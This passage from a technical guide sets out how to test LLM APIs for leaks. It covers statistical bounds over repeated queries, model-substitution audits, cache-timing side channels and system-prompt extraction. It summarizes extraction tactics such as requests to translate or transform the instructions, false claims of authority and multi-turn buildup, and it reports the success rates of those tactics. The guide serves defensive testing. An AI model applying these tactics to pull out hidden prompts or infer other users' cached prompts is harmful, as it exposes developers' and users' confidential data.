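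The simpler method underestimated the risk because a request that fails 100 times out of 100 gets an observed rate of zero, and the formula then predicts that it will always fail. When an attack randomly altered letters in requests to GPT-4.1-mini, 92.6% of requests eventually succeeded, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta model 89.4%. A tester can therefore overstate the risk by applying the formula to an overall average, or understate it by applying the formula to each prompt's small sample. The fitted distribution also describes only the requests and the attack that produced it, so a test for leaked secrets would need its own fit.

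Repeated queries do not always produce separate attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes results with 100 stored answers for each harmful request, where the researchers had sent the same prompt each time at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Every answer was genuine, and some differed slightly because of how the server grouped requests, but in effect they were one attempt copied 100 times. The paper recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of queries. In its main experiments this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A much lower ratio is a sign of dependence, but a high one does not prove independence, since a model can word the same refusal in 100 different ways. The next section covers how an API itself can cause such dependence.

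### What a clean result is worth

Many tests end without a single leak. That doesn't show that the leak rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. With n independent queries, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 clean queries the bound is about 0.3%.

At a leak rate of 0.3%, an adversary who sends 1,000 queries gets at least one leak 95% of the time. The same holds for a clean test of any size n, because the upper bound on the leak rate is defined as the rate at which n queries would produce a leak 95% of the time. A clean test therefore gives little assurance against an adversary who can send as many queries as the tester did. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a leak as rare as the phone number's, one call in 2,000, a tester needs about 6,000 independent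 queries with no leak.

Now suppose the 1,000 queries were ten prompts sent 100 times each. The answers to one prompt tend to agree, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if a prompt either always leaks or never does. With m repeats per prompt, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent queries that would carry as much information, is

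n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. The bound for 20 independent queries with no leaks is about 14%, nearly fifty times the bound the tester might have reported. The table shows the effective sample size for other arrangements of the same 1,000 queries, also with ρ = 0.5.

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no leaks |
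|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 14% |

The 14% is an approximation, and the exact bound depends on how leak rates vary across prompts. If some prompts leak a little over half the time and the others never leak, the bound is about 15%. If the rates follow a Beta distribution with the same ρ, it is about 6%, because that distribution includes many prompts with small but nonzero leak rates, which 100 repeats have a good chance of exposing.

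The tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because the results don't vary. They can borrow a value from a pilot that produces leaks, for instance one with a planted canary and no instruction to keep it secret. The cautious alternative is to assume ρ = 1 and count prompts instead of queries. Ten clean prompts then give a bound of about 26%.

All these bounds concern the average rate over prompts like the ones in the test. They put no upper limit on p*, the rate for the best prompt anyone could write. A thousand polite requests for the system prompt can all fail while one request to translate "the text above" works every time.

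### A design that holds up

For a fixed budget, a tester learns most about the average rate from many prompts with few repeats. One way to organize such a test is as follows:

1. Write or generate several hundred prompts that take different approaches. If fifty prompts are paraphrases of one template, their answers will be alike, and the template should count as the unit.
2. Send each prompt two to five times, each time in a fresh session. Without any repeats, the tester can't estimate ρ.
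3. Compute the interval around the leak rate by resampling whole prompts. Draw as many prompts as the test had, with replacement, keep all the answers to each one, and compute the leak rate. Do this 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.
4. Take the few prompts that leaked most and send each of them many more times. Only the new calls should count towards their rates, because the prompts that looked best in the first round were partly lucky.

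Resampling single answers in the third step would make the interval too narrow, because it would count 100 answers to one prompt as 100 independent pieces of evidence. If nothing leaked, every resample gives a rate of zero and the interval has no width, so the tester should report the bound from the effective sample size instead. When a test covers several secrets, the tester should treat them the same way as prompts. A later section covers the same problem for training records, which often come in related groups.

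Feng and colleagues' results support testing many requests rather than repeating each one many times. In their calculations, the variance of the fitted parameters is inversely proportional to the number of requests. In a simulation, 50 attempts per request gave nearly the same estimates as 1,000. On real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average prediction error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. But the fourth step is necessary, because an adversary who finds one good prompt will use it thousands of times.

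### Counting bits

When a secret leaks in pieces, bits of information measure the leakage better than a count of successes. The mutual information I(Z;T) between an answer Z and a secret T is the average number of bits by which reading the answer reduces the observer's uncertainty about the secret.

A random nine-digit number has log2(10^9), or 29.9, bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so no strategy can guarantee finding the number in fewer than 30 questions. An adversary who can ask "is it below 500 million?" and keep halving the range needs at most 30. An adversary who tests one digit at a time may need 90, because most of the answers are a likely "no", which gives less than one bit.

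The chain rule adds up the information from N answers:

I(Z_1, …, Z_N; T) = I(Z_1; T) + I(Z_2; T | Z_1) + … + I(Z_N; T | Z_1, …, Z_(N−1))

Total leakage is the sum of the information each answer adds to the earlier ones, so an exact repeat adds nothing. If no answer can add more than I_max bits, N answers leak at most N × I_max bits.

Fano's inequality turns bits into a limit on guessing. If the secret is one of K equally likely values, an observer who has received I bits guesses wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log2 K. Together with the chain rule, this gives a minimum number of queries for an adversary who wants an error probability of at most err:

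N ≥ ((1 − err) × log2 K − 1) / I_max

For the nine-digit number and an error of 5%, the numerator is 27.4 bits. Recovering the number therefore takes at least 28 queries if each answer leaks one bit, and at least 2,740 if each leaks a hundredth of a bit.

Like p*, I_max has to be the maximum over all possible histories, because a query can leak much more after some histories than it does at the start. For example, an assistant might print its 1,000-bit system prompt for anyone who gives a four-digit code, and confirm the code one digit at a time. An adversary then needs at most 41 queries, up to 40 to find the code and one to collect the prompt. At the start, though, testing a digit reveals only about 0.47 bits, and trying a whole code reveals about 0.1 bits on average because it almost always fails. Using the larger of these two figures as I_max would wrongly suggest that the adversary needs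 around 2,000 queries.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies this accounting to attacks on language models. It proposes that an attack needs at least log2(1/err) / I queries to keep its probability of failure at or below err, where I is the information, in bits, that one answer leaks. Doubling I would halve this minimum.

The law does not hold in general for yes-or-no secrets, although it is presented as covering them. Suppose half of an assistant's users have a certain health condition, and the assistant truthfully answers whether a given user has it. One answer gives one bit, which fully reveals the secret, but the law would require at least 6.6 queries for an error of 1%. Fano's inequality requires only about 0.92 bits, since nobody can learn more than one bit about a one-bit secret. For a secret with K possible values, where K is large, the minimum based on log2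 K does hold.

Kaneko and Baldwin's argument is better supported when the answers are noisy. They describe an adversary who keeps a running total of the evidence for "yes" over "no" and stops once it passes a threshold. If the answers are independent given the secret, and each gives only a weak hint, the number of queries needed grows with log(1/err) and shrinks as the information per answer rises.

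They also tested the law on seven models, with attacks on system prompts, jailbreaks, and attempts to recover text that researchers had made a model unlearn. An attack on a system prompt counted as successful if the recovered text reached 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a score for how much of one text appears in the same order in another. Each attack could send up to 2,000 queries. Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning.

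For attacks that adapt to the replies, the number of queries needed fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the estimated information leaked per answer. On logarithmic axes, the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so these attacks made little use of the extra information. Lower temperatures reduced the leak per answer and raised the number of queries needed.

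The experiments are good evidence that attacks take more queries when token probabilities and reasoning are hidden, but weaker evidence for the law itself. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much information an answer gives about whether the attack succeeded, not about the hidden prompt. That information can't exceed the uncertainty in the attack's outcome. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,000 queries, and its outcome has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. For an attack that works once in 100 tries, the figures are about 100 queries and 0.08 bits. Part of the inverse relation may therefore follow from how they defined information leaked and queries needed. They also estimated the information with trained neural networks, which give lower bounds, not exact values.

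### Adding up differential privacy

Differential privacy has a rule for repeated queries called composition. If each of q answers satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, all of them together satisfy it with parameter qε, even if the adversary chooses each query after reading the earlier answers. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which allows a probability to change by a factor of about 22,000. A tighter version of the rule grows roughly with the square root of q if a small δ is allowed. With δ = 10^-5, it gives ε of about 5.9 for the same hundred answers.

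Composition applies only if each answer comes from a procedure that satisfies the inequality for the secret in question, whatever the earlier answers were. Most APIs don't meet this requirement. Ordinary sampling adds randomness, but that randomness isn't calibrated to hide anything. With top-k truncation, a token may be possible under one system prompt and impossible under another, and no finite ε bounds that difference. The provider would also have to count a person's queries across all their sessions and accounts, or the total wouldn't bound what that person could learn.

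For a model trained with differential privacy, the limit on what it leaks about its training records holds however many queries someone sends. Training adds the noise, and later calculations on the weights can't weaken the guarantee, a result known as post-processing. The guarantee doesn't cover anything a developer later puts in the context.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares adding fresh noise to every answer with reusing the same noise. A program acting for a patient sends health measurements to an outside service, with noise added to hide the true values. If the program draws fresh noise each time, a service that asks q times can combine the answers, and the error in its estimate falls roughly as 1/√q. In a simulation with US health survey data, the average error fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. The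 paper's alternative, RootGuard, adds noise to each measurement once, stores the result, and calculates every later answer from the stored value. The service's error then stayed the same however often it asked.

Leakage also adds up across related values. A program that disguises a patient's height and body mass index separately reveals information about the height twice. The second release can reveal much more than its ε suggests when a small change in one value causes a large change in the other. Anshumaan and colleagues give the example of 1/x on the range from 1 to 100, where the effective ε can be about 100 times the stated one. RootGuard avoids this by calculating the second value from the disguised first one, but it protects only the values that the program recognizes as sensitive.

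### Sixteen questions about the same numbers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of accumulation in detail in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. In their setting, a small business disguises its prices and costs before asking a cloud model for help with pricing, and the provider tries to work out the real figures. The provider only has to keep the firm's history and link the queries by account; it doesn't choose the questions.

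Real firms don't publish their unit costs, so Li and colleagues generated 300 artificial firms in six sectors, with profit margins based on public US statistics. They used 50 firms for development and 250 for testing. The attacker knows how each disguise works and the typical prices and margins for each type of product, but not the disguise's secret settings. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 5 percentage points of the true margin or within 10% of the true unit cost.

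They tried four main ways to disguise the numbers in a prompt. The simplest multiplies every amount by one secret factor between 0.1 and 10, and a variant uses a separate factor for each amount. A third replaces the numbers with others in the same order. The last uses the released code of Prϵϵmpt, a system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues that adds noise to sensitive numbers.

After a single prompt, three of the four looked safe, because the attacker found margins at most 4.4 percentage points more often than by guessing from sector statistics. Li and colleagues then let 60 firms each ask 16 questions about the same product, with a new disguise for every question.

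| Disguise | Margins found after 1 query | Margins found after 16 | Unit costs found after 1 query | Unit costs found after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from sector statistics | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| One secret factor per prompt | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Separate factor for each amount | 17.8% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Order-preserving replacement | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |
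| Prϵϵmpt's code, ε = 2 | 18.9% | 51.1% | not given | 23.9 points higher |

The rise from 25.0% to 59.4% has a 95% interval of 23.9 to 45.0 points. Li and colleagues ran each firm three times with different random disguises, for 180 results, but computed the interval by resampling whole firms. The rise in unit costs for the same disguise, from 20.6% to 26.7%, could be chance.

If each prompt multiplies a price by a new secret factor, repeated queries narrow the range of possible true prices. Suppose the true price is 100 and the factors are between 0.1 and 10. If the first prompt shows 50, the true price must be between 5 and 500. If the second shows 700, it must be between 70 and 7,000, so both together leave 70 to 500. Li and colleagues prove that after n queries the remaining range, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks on average in proportion to 2/(n + 1). After 16 queries, the highest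 possible price is typically about 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 100 times after one query.

To test whether reusing a disguise helps, they needed a different attacker. The default one reads one price and one cost at a time, so testing with it would make repeated prompts with identical numbers look safe even if they weren't. They instead used an attacker that considers all the products in a prompt together. When each query had a new order-preserving disguise, this attacker's success on margins rose from 23.9% to 53.9%. When one disguise was reused throughout, it rose from 23.9% to 24.4%. The difference between the two gains was 29.4 points, with an interval of 18.3 to 40.6.

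Li and colleagues also prove that reuse limits the total leakage. If the whole history uses one secret and the choice of fields is fixed in advance, all the prompts together reveal no more than a single exact view of every disguised field. But that view may already reveal too much. For example, multiplying every amount by the same factor turns a jacket's cost of 90.01 and price of 104.03 into 169.13 and 195.47. The margin is 13.5% in both versions, so the first prompt reveals it, and reusing the factor can't hide it.

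The ceiling is also looser than the measured result. A stronger attacker against the reused order-preserving disguise improved from 24.4% to 30.0%, and the interval includes gains of up to about 14 points. Some fresh disguises don't leak more over time, because a disguise that depends only on the order of the numbers reveals only that order, however many prompts are sent. The version Li and colleagues tested leaked because it tied each number to its position on a public scale, a detail they chose themselves when filling out an earlier published design.

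Prϵϵmpt's released code also shows why a stated ε is not enough to bound leakage over repeated queries. The code bases the range of its noise on the size of the number it is hiding. It can turn 99 into 2 but can never turn 100 into 2, so an observer who sees a 2 can rule out 100. No finite ε covers both numbers, so there is no finite per-query bound to add up over 16 queries. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the range in advance and storing one disguised value for each number, but they did not test either change.

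The main gains persisted with a new set of firms, under several changes to the assumed economy, and when prices and costs drifted by up to 5% between queries. However, Prϵϵmpt's gain at ε = 0.5 disappeared in several of these checks. Having a language model read the text around the numbers added at most 2.5 points, though the artificial prompts contained few clues in their text. No real firm took part, and a provider with better information than sector statistics might recover more. Li and colleagues did not test reuse with drifting values, which would require a firm to decide when a price has changed enough to need a new disguise.

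## Checking the API before testing it

The formulas in the last section describe calls to a fixed system that treats every call alike. Before relying on them, a tester should check whether the same model answers every call, whether earlier calls affect later ones, and whether response times reveal what other users send. She should then run the whole leakage test on a case with nothing to find.

### Is one fixed model answering?

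The model name in a request doesn't guarantee that the same model answers every call. The company behind the API may compress the model to save money, train it further, or send some calls to a different model. If the model changes between the calls with the secret and the calls without it, the answers will differ, and the tester may report a leak that doesn't exist.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking an API as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both samples could come from the same distribution. For a model with published weights, the reference is a copy that the tester runs herself. For a closed model, it can be earlier answers from the same API, which can reveal changes since then but not whether the API was serving the right model to begin with.

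Counting identical answers doesn't work, because two long answers sampled at temperature 1 almost never match exactly, even from one model. The test counts partial matches instead. For two answers to the same prompt, the string kernel k is the number of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the API's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two)

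Suppose the answers are one word long, and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time while the API returns it 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two API answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an API answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero on average if the models were identical.

Samples from identical models still differ by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance can produce. One method is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and compute the distance between the groups each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

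Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and answers of up to 50 tokens. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for models with lower numerical precision or a watermark. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

An audit in the summer of 2024 tested 31 endpoints on which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning their answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. One company's Llama-3 8B gave answers about as far from those of the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

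Newer methods are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the tester can compare these frequencies. With five such questions, asked 50 times each, the method distinguished 16 current models from one another. An audit cost an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they priced, plus a one-time cost of up to a dollar for the 5,000 stored answers used as a reference.

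However, changes to the system prompt or the settings can also make an endpoint fail. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona, a long neutral context or a preference for certain options, it failed all 100 audits in each case, although the model was the same. A developer should therefore collect her reference answers with the same system prompt and settings as the application. An outsider who sees an endpoint fail can't tell whether the model or the hidden prompt is different.

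*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor an API continuously for changes. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and compares the average probabilities of the top tokens over time. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But the method needs token probabilities, which several leading models no longer return.

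*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model from its text output alone. B3IT searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at low temperature, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that a tester using B3IT must find these prompts separately for each endpoint, and perhaps again after each change. It uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints instead.

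None of these methods works well against a provider that recognizes the audit prompts and sends only those to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that even when a provider doesn't do this, tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and random variation in the computation defeats methods based on probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues reduce that variation by averaging, so the two papers' results conflict less than they seem to.

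### Unofficial resellers

The risk is greater when a tester reaches a model through a "shadow API", a service that resells access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where it sends the requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three services, with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

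Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. On two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints most resembled the right model but were still unusually far from it. Users might not notice the substitutions in ordinary use, since a cheap model can do nearly as well as an expensive one on easy tasks. But on a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services.

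A fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried both tests on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model:

| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model equality testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

The results also depend on the prompts. Model equality testing flagged 11 of the 24 commercial endpoints on competition mathematics and 16 on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass in one period does not guarantee that later requests would pass.

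A leakage test run through a reseller also tests the reseller, which may add its own instructions and receives everything in the request, including the secret. A tester who has to use a reseller should use invented secrets.

### Does the API keep state?

Conversation memory, the account's history, stored answers and updates to the model can all make later calls differ from earlier ones.

To check whether the application has a memory, the tester can plant a canary in one session ("my locker code is 7QX-41M") and ask for it in a new session, first from the same account and then from another. If it comes back in the same account, the application has a memory, and if it comes back in the other account, the tester has found a serious leak. Even if it doesn't come back, a memory could still influence answers, so the tester can also apply model equality testing to answers from a heavily used account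 and a new one. This comparison can also reveal whether limits or filters triggered by earlier attacks have changed the answers.

**Stored answers.** Some services save money through semantic caching, which means returning an old answer when a new question is similar enough. Gao and colleagues noted that one of the nine companies in their audit disclosed doing this. To detect it, the tester can request a random 20-letter string several times at temperature 1. If the same string keeps coming back, either the service stores answers or the model's choices are far less random than they should be. In both cases, a thousand repeats may give little more information than one. If the service compares only user messages and ignores the system prompt, calls without the secret may return answers that the model wrote when the secret was in its prompt.

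**Silent updates.** *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may update a model without announcing it or changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a two-week test has about a 3% chance of running into a change. For the provider with the highest rate, 2.2 a year, the chance is about 8%. If the tester sends all the calls with the secret in the first week and all the calls without it in the second, any update in between will look like a leak. Choosing at random, for each call, whether to include the secret makes an update affect both groups about equally. Repeating the identity check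 at the start, middle and end of the test shows whether an update occurred.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

Even at temperature 0, identical requests often get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one large open model at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

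An API can answer the same prompt differently partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the chips split up long sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change a token's score slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

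When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. An improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Testers can use this mode on an open model they run themselves, but they can't turn it on by sending queries to an API.

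Besides batching, reusing stored results can change a model's output. Servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with one request at a time, a fixed seed and temperature 0, on 80 tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns. Without the reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. With it, one 7-billion-parameter model's output differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at 4-bit. Each version was reproducible once the researchers restored the same stored results, so the differences came from the reuse and not from chance.

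Repeated calls at temperature 0 mostly return the same answer. When answers vary, it is because of traffic and stored results, which neighbouring calls are likely to share, so the answers are not independent. In a leakage test, a different answer therefore does not show that the secret caused the difference. A secret that seems to be absent may also come out occasionally if its first token is almost as probable as the top one.

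*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) shows that rounding can also affect the text at higher temperatures, though ordinary sampling usually causes far more variation there. Where the API allows it, a tester should run the main test at the application's own temperature, add a run at temperature 1, and count repeated queries at temperature 0 as roughly one query.

### Does timing reveal other users' prompts?

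Reusing the beginning of a prompt, or prompt caching, also makes answers arrive sooner. If users share a cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. Their procedure was as follows:

1. To time an uncached prompt, send 5,000 random letters separated by spaces and request one token of output. Two such prompts will practically never begin with the same 15 letters, so nothing useful can be in the cache.
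2. To time a cached prompt, send a new random prompt from a "victim" account, up to 25 times. Then, from an "attacker" account, send a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and time the response.
3. Collect 250 times of each kind, in random order, so that a busy hour affects both.
4. Compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If 70% of the "cached" responses arrive within half a second but only 10% of the others do, the gap at that point is 0.6. The test uses the largest such gap in the direction of faster cached responses.
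5. Start with one account in both roles, then use two accounts in the same organization, then accounts in different organizations.

Gu and colleagues counted only p-values below 10^-8 as significant, and used an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated users shared a cache. OpenAI was among the seven, for one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Gu and colleagues told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed the problem.

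A shared cache mainly lets an attacker confirm a guess. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as the prompts became very short. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, which they would have needed to extract an unknown prompt one token at a time. Each attempt also puts the attacker's guess into the cache, so a second measurement may detect that guess. Prompts built from a known template, with gaps for personal details, could be easier targets.

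Timing tests can also miss a cache. DeepSeek had one, and its responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, but response times showed no difference. The tester should check both response times and token counts.

OpenAI now turns on caching by default for supported models. When it launched caching, OpenAI said that organizations do not share caches. According to its current documentation, stored results on GPT-5.6 and later models last at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays more. Microsoft does not share caches between Azure subscriptions, and its standard option removes them within an hour of last use. According to their 2024 documentation, Anthropic limited cache sharing to one organization and DeepSeek limited it to one user.

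Keeping each organization's cache separate does not separate the customers of one application. All the airline's passengers reach the model through the airline's account, so one of them could send a guess at another's message and watch for a fast reply. OpenAI recommends giving each customer a separate cache key, partly to prevent this. The developer should run Gu and colleagues' test with two of her own customer accounts, and should not pass the cached token count to users.

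### The same secret in both arms

In the earlier example of two system prompts that name different suppliers, the developer sends the same queries to both versions, called arms, and trains a classifier to tell the answers apart. Before trusting the result, she should run the entire procedure with the same supplier in both arms. The classifier then has no difference to learn, so any advantage beyond chance comes from the test setup. This control tests the comparison itself, unlike a negative control, which removes the secret.

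Chauvin and colleagues did this for their method by comparing each original model with itself 1,000 times, and Miao and colleagues included the unchanged model for each of their 16. The control can reveal several kinds of fault:

- The arms may run at different times or from different accounts, so that an update or a rate limit affects only one.
- The classifier may have seen some of the test answers during training.
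- The shuffling test described above assumes that any answer could equally well have come from either arm. If answers arrive in related groups, that is false, and the test reports differences too often.
- The tester may pick the best of several attacks. If six useless attack programs each make 100 guesses, the best will show an advantage of about 0.13 on average.

A single same-secret run without a false alarm proves little. At a 5% significance level, 40 same-secret runs should give about two false alarms, and six or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If 40 full runs cost too much, the developer can make each one smaller, though some faults only show up at full size.

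The control uses the same name in both arms, so it can't detect a fault caused by a difference between the two secrets. For example, on its newer models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. If one supplier's name brings the prompt to 1,025 tokens and the other's to 1,022, only the first arm can use the cache, and its answers may differ in speed and occasionally in wording. The developer should therefore choose secrets with the same number of tokens.

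A test that can't detect anything will also pass the control, so the developer needs one more run in which the secret certainly leaks, for instance with an instruction to mention the supplier in every tenth answer. If the test misses that leak, its clean results are not evidence that the API doesn't leak.

### What to log

The tester can't reconstruct most of these details afterwards, so she should save the complete request and response for every call, and record the following:

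| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Arm, secret, prompt, repeat number and position in the random order | Dependence between queries, and drift during the test |
| Time sent, time of the first token and time of the last, in one time zone | Silent updates, busy periods and caching |
| Model name requested, model name returned and any backend identifier | Substitution and updates |
| All settings sent, including reasoning effort, with any warnings | Settings that the API ignores |
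| Full context, including the system prompt and stored memories | Changes that the application made before the call |
| Account, organization, session, end-user label and cache key | Account history and shared caches |
| Input, cached and output tokens | Caching that affects only one arm |
| Errors, refusals, timeouts and retries | Answers missing from one arm more than the other |
| Results of the identity checks and same-secret runs | Whether the API stayed the same throughout |

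Automatic retries can hide a leak. If the test program repeats failed calls without recording them, and a filter blocks exactly the replies that contain the secret, the saved answers will show no leak even though the pattern of failures reveals the secret.

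## Testing whether the hidden prompt can be recovered or recognised

Once the API has passed these checks, the tester can try to extract the system prompt. The procedure depends on what she already knows. A developer who wrote the prompt can put markers in it and search the replies for them. An outsider who has never seen it can only compare several extractions. Someone who suspects that a service uses a particular prompt can compare its answers with those of a copy she runs with that prompt.

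### When the tester wrote the prompt

A developer can test her own prompt with canaries:

1. For every call, generate new random strings of 16 letters and digits and put one each near the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. A model may recite only the first part.
2. Collect many different requests of each type. Ordinary requests are what customers really ask, including what the assistant can do. Adversarial requests include direct demands for the instructions, requests to transform the instructions instead of repeating them, false claims of authority, and conversations that build up to the demand over several turns.
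3. Send each request a few times, in random order and in fresh sessions.
4. Search the replies for the canaries, for pieces of them, and for sentences of the prompt.
5. Report a separate leak rate, with an interval, for each type of request.

A canary of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10^28 possible values, so a complete match is almost certainly not chance, but a short partial match can be. A reply of 2,000 random characters would contain some three-character piece of a given canary about 11% of the time, and a five-character piece about once in 38,000 replies. Since real replies aren't random, the developer should measure the chance rate by scoring each reply against the canaries from other calls. This control needs no extra queries, but it works only if every call has its own canary. A reused canary can also come back from a stored answer or a memory, which would look like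 a fresh leak.

Models may treat a meaningless string differently from a real secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the same string poses a different risk when the prompt calls it an API key, and a model may then be more or less likely to reveal it. If the real secret is a supplier's name, the developer should therefore run some trials with a name drawn at random from a long list of invented supplier names.

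Canaries also don't measure how much of the prompt's wording leaks. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) uses two scores to measure this. The exact score counts a success only if every sentence of the prompt appears in the extracted text. The approximate score counts a success if at least 90% of the prompt's tokens appear in the right order, even with other text in between. With GPT-4, the same attack recovered 63.3% of prompts by the exact score and 86.0% by the approximate one.

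Neither score reflects which part of the prompt leaked. If a 200-token prompt has one sensitive sentence of 15 tokens, a reply containing everything else scores 92.5% and counts as a success, while a reply containing only that sentence scores 7.5% and counts as a failure. The developer should therefore score her sensitive sentences one by one. She should also translate foreign-language replies back before scoring, as Jiang and colleagues did for their word-based scores. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) instead measures how much the extracted prompt helps in a later attack, such as hijacking the assistant's task.

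An average success rate across types of request hides how well the best type works. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried three types of adversarial request on five models. They counted a request as successful if the reply had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the true prompt, which measures closeness in meaning. Against GPT-4 with long prompts, the three types succeeded 45.5%, 60% and 87% of the time. The average is 64%, but an attacker who tries all three will keep using the best one. The upper bound for a test with no leaks also applies to each type separately, so 50 different requests of one type without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 6% for that type.

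Many developers add an instruction not to reveal the prompt, but its effect depends a lot on the model. In Das and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of prompt extraction to 0% on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but left it between 65% and 75% on Gemma-2. But the paper lists identical rates for all three request types in each of these runs, so the rates may not be separate measurements. Jiang and colleagues tested such an instruction on two small open models and found it effective against adversarial requests in only 18% of cases. Developers who rely on one should test their prompts with and without it.

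### When the tester has never seen the prompt

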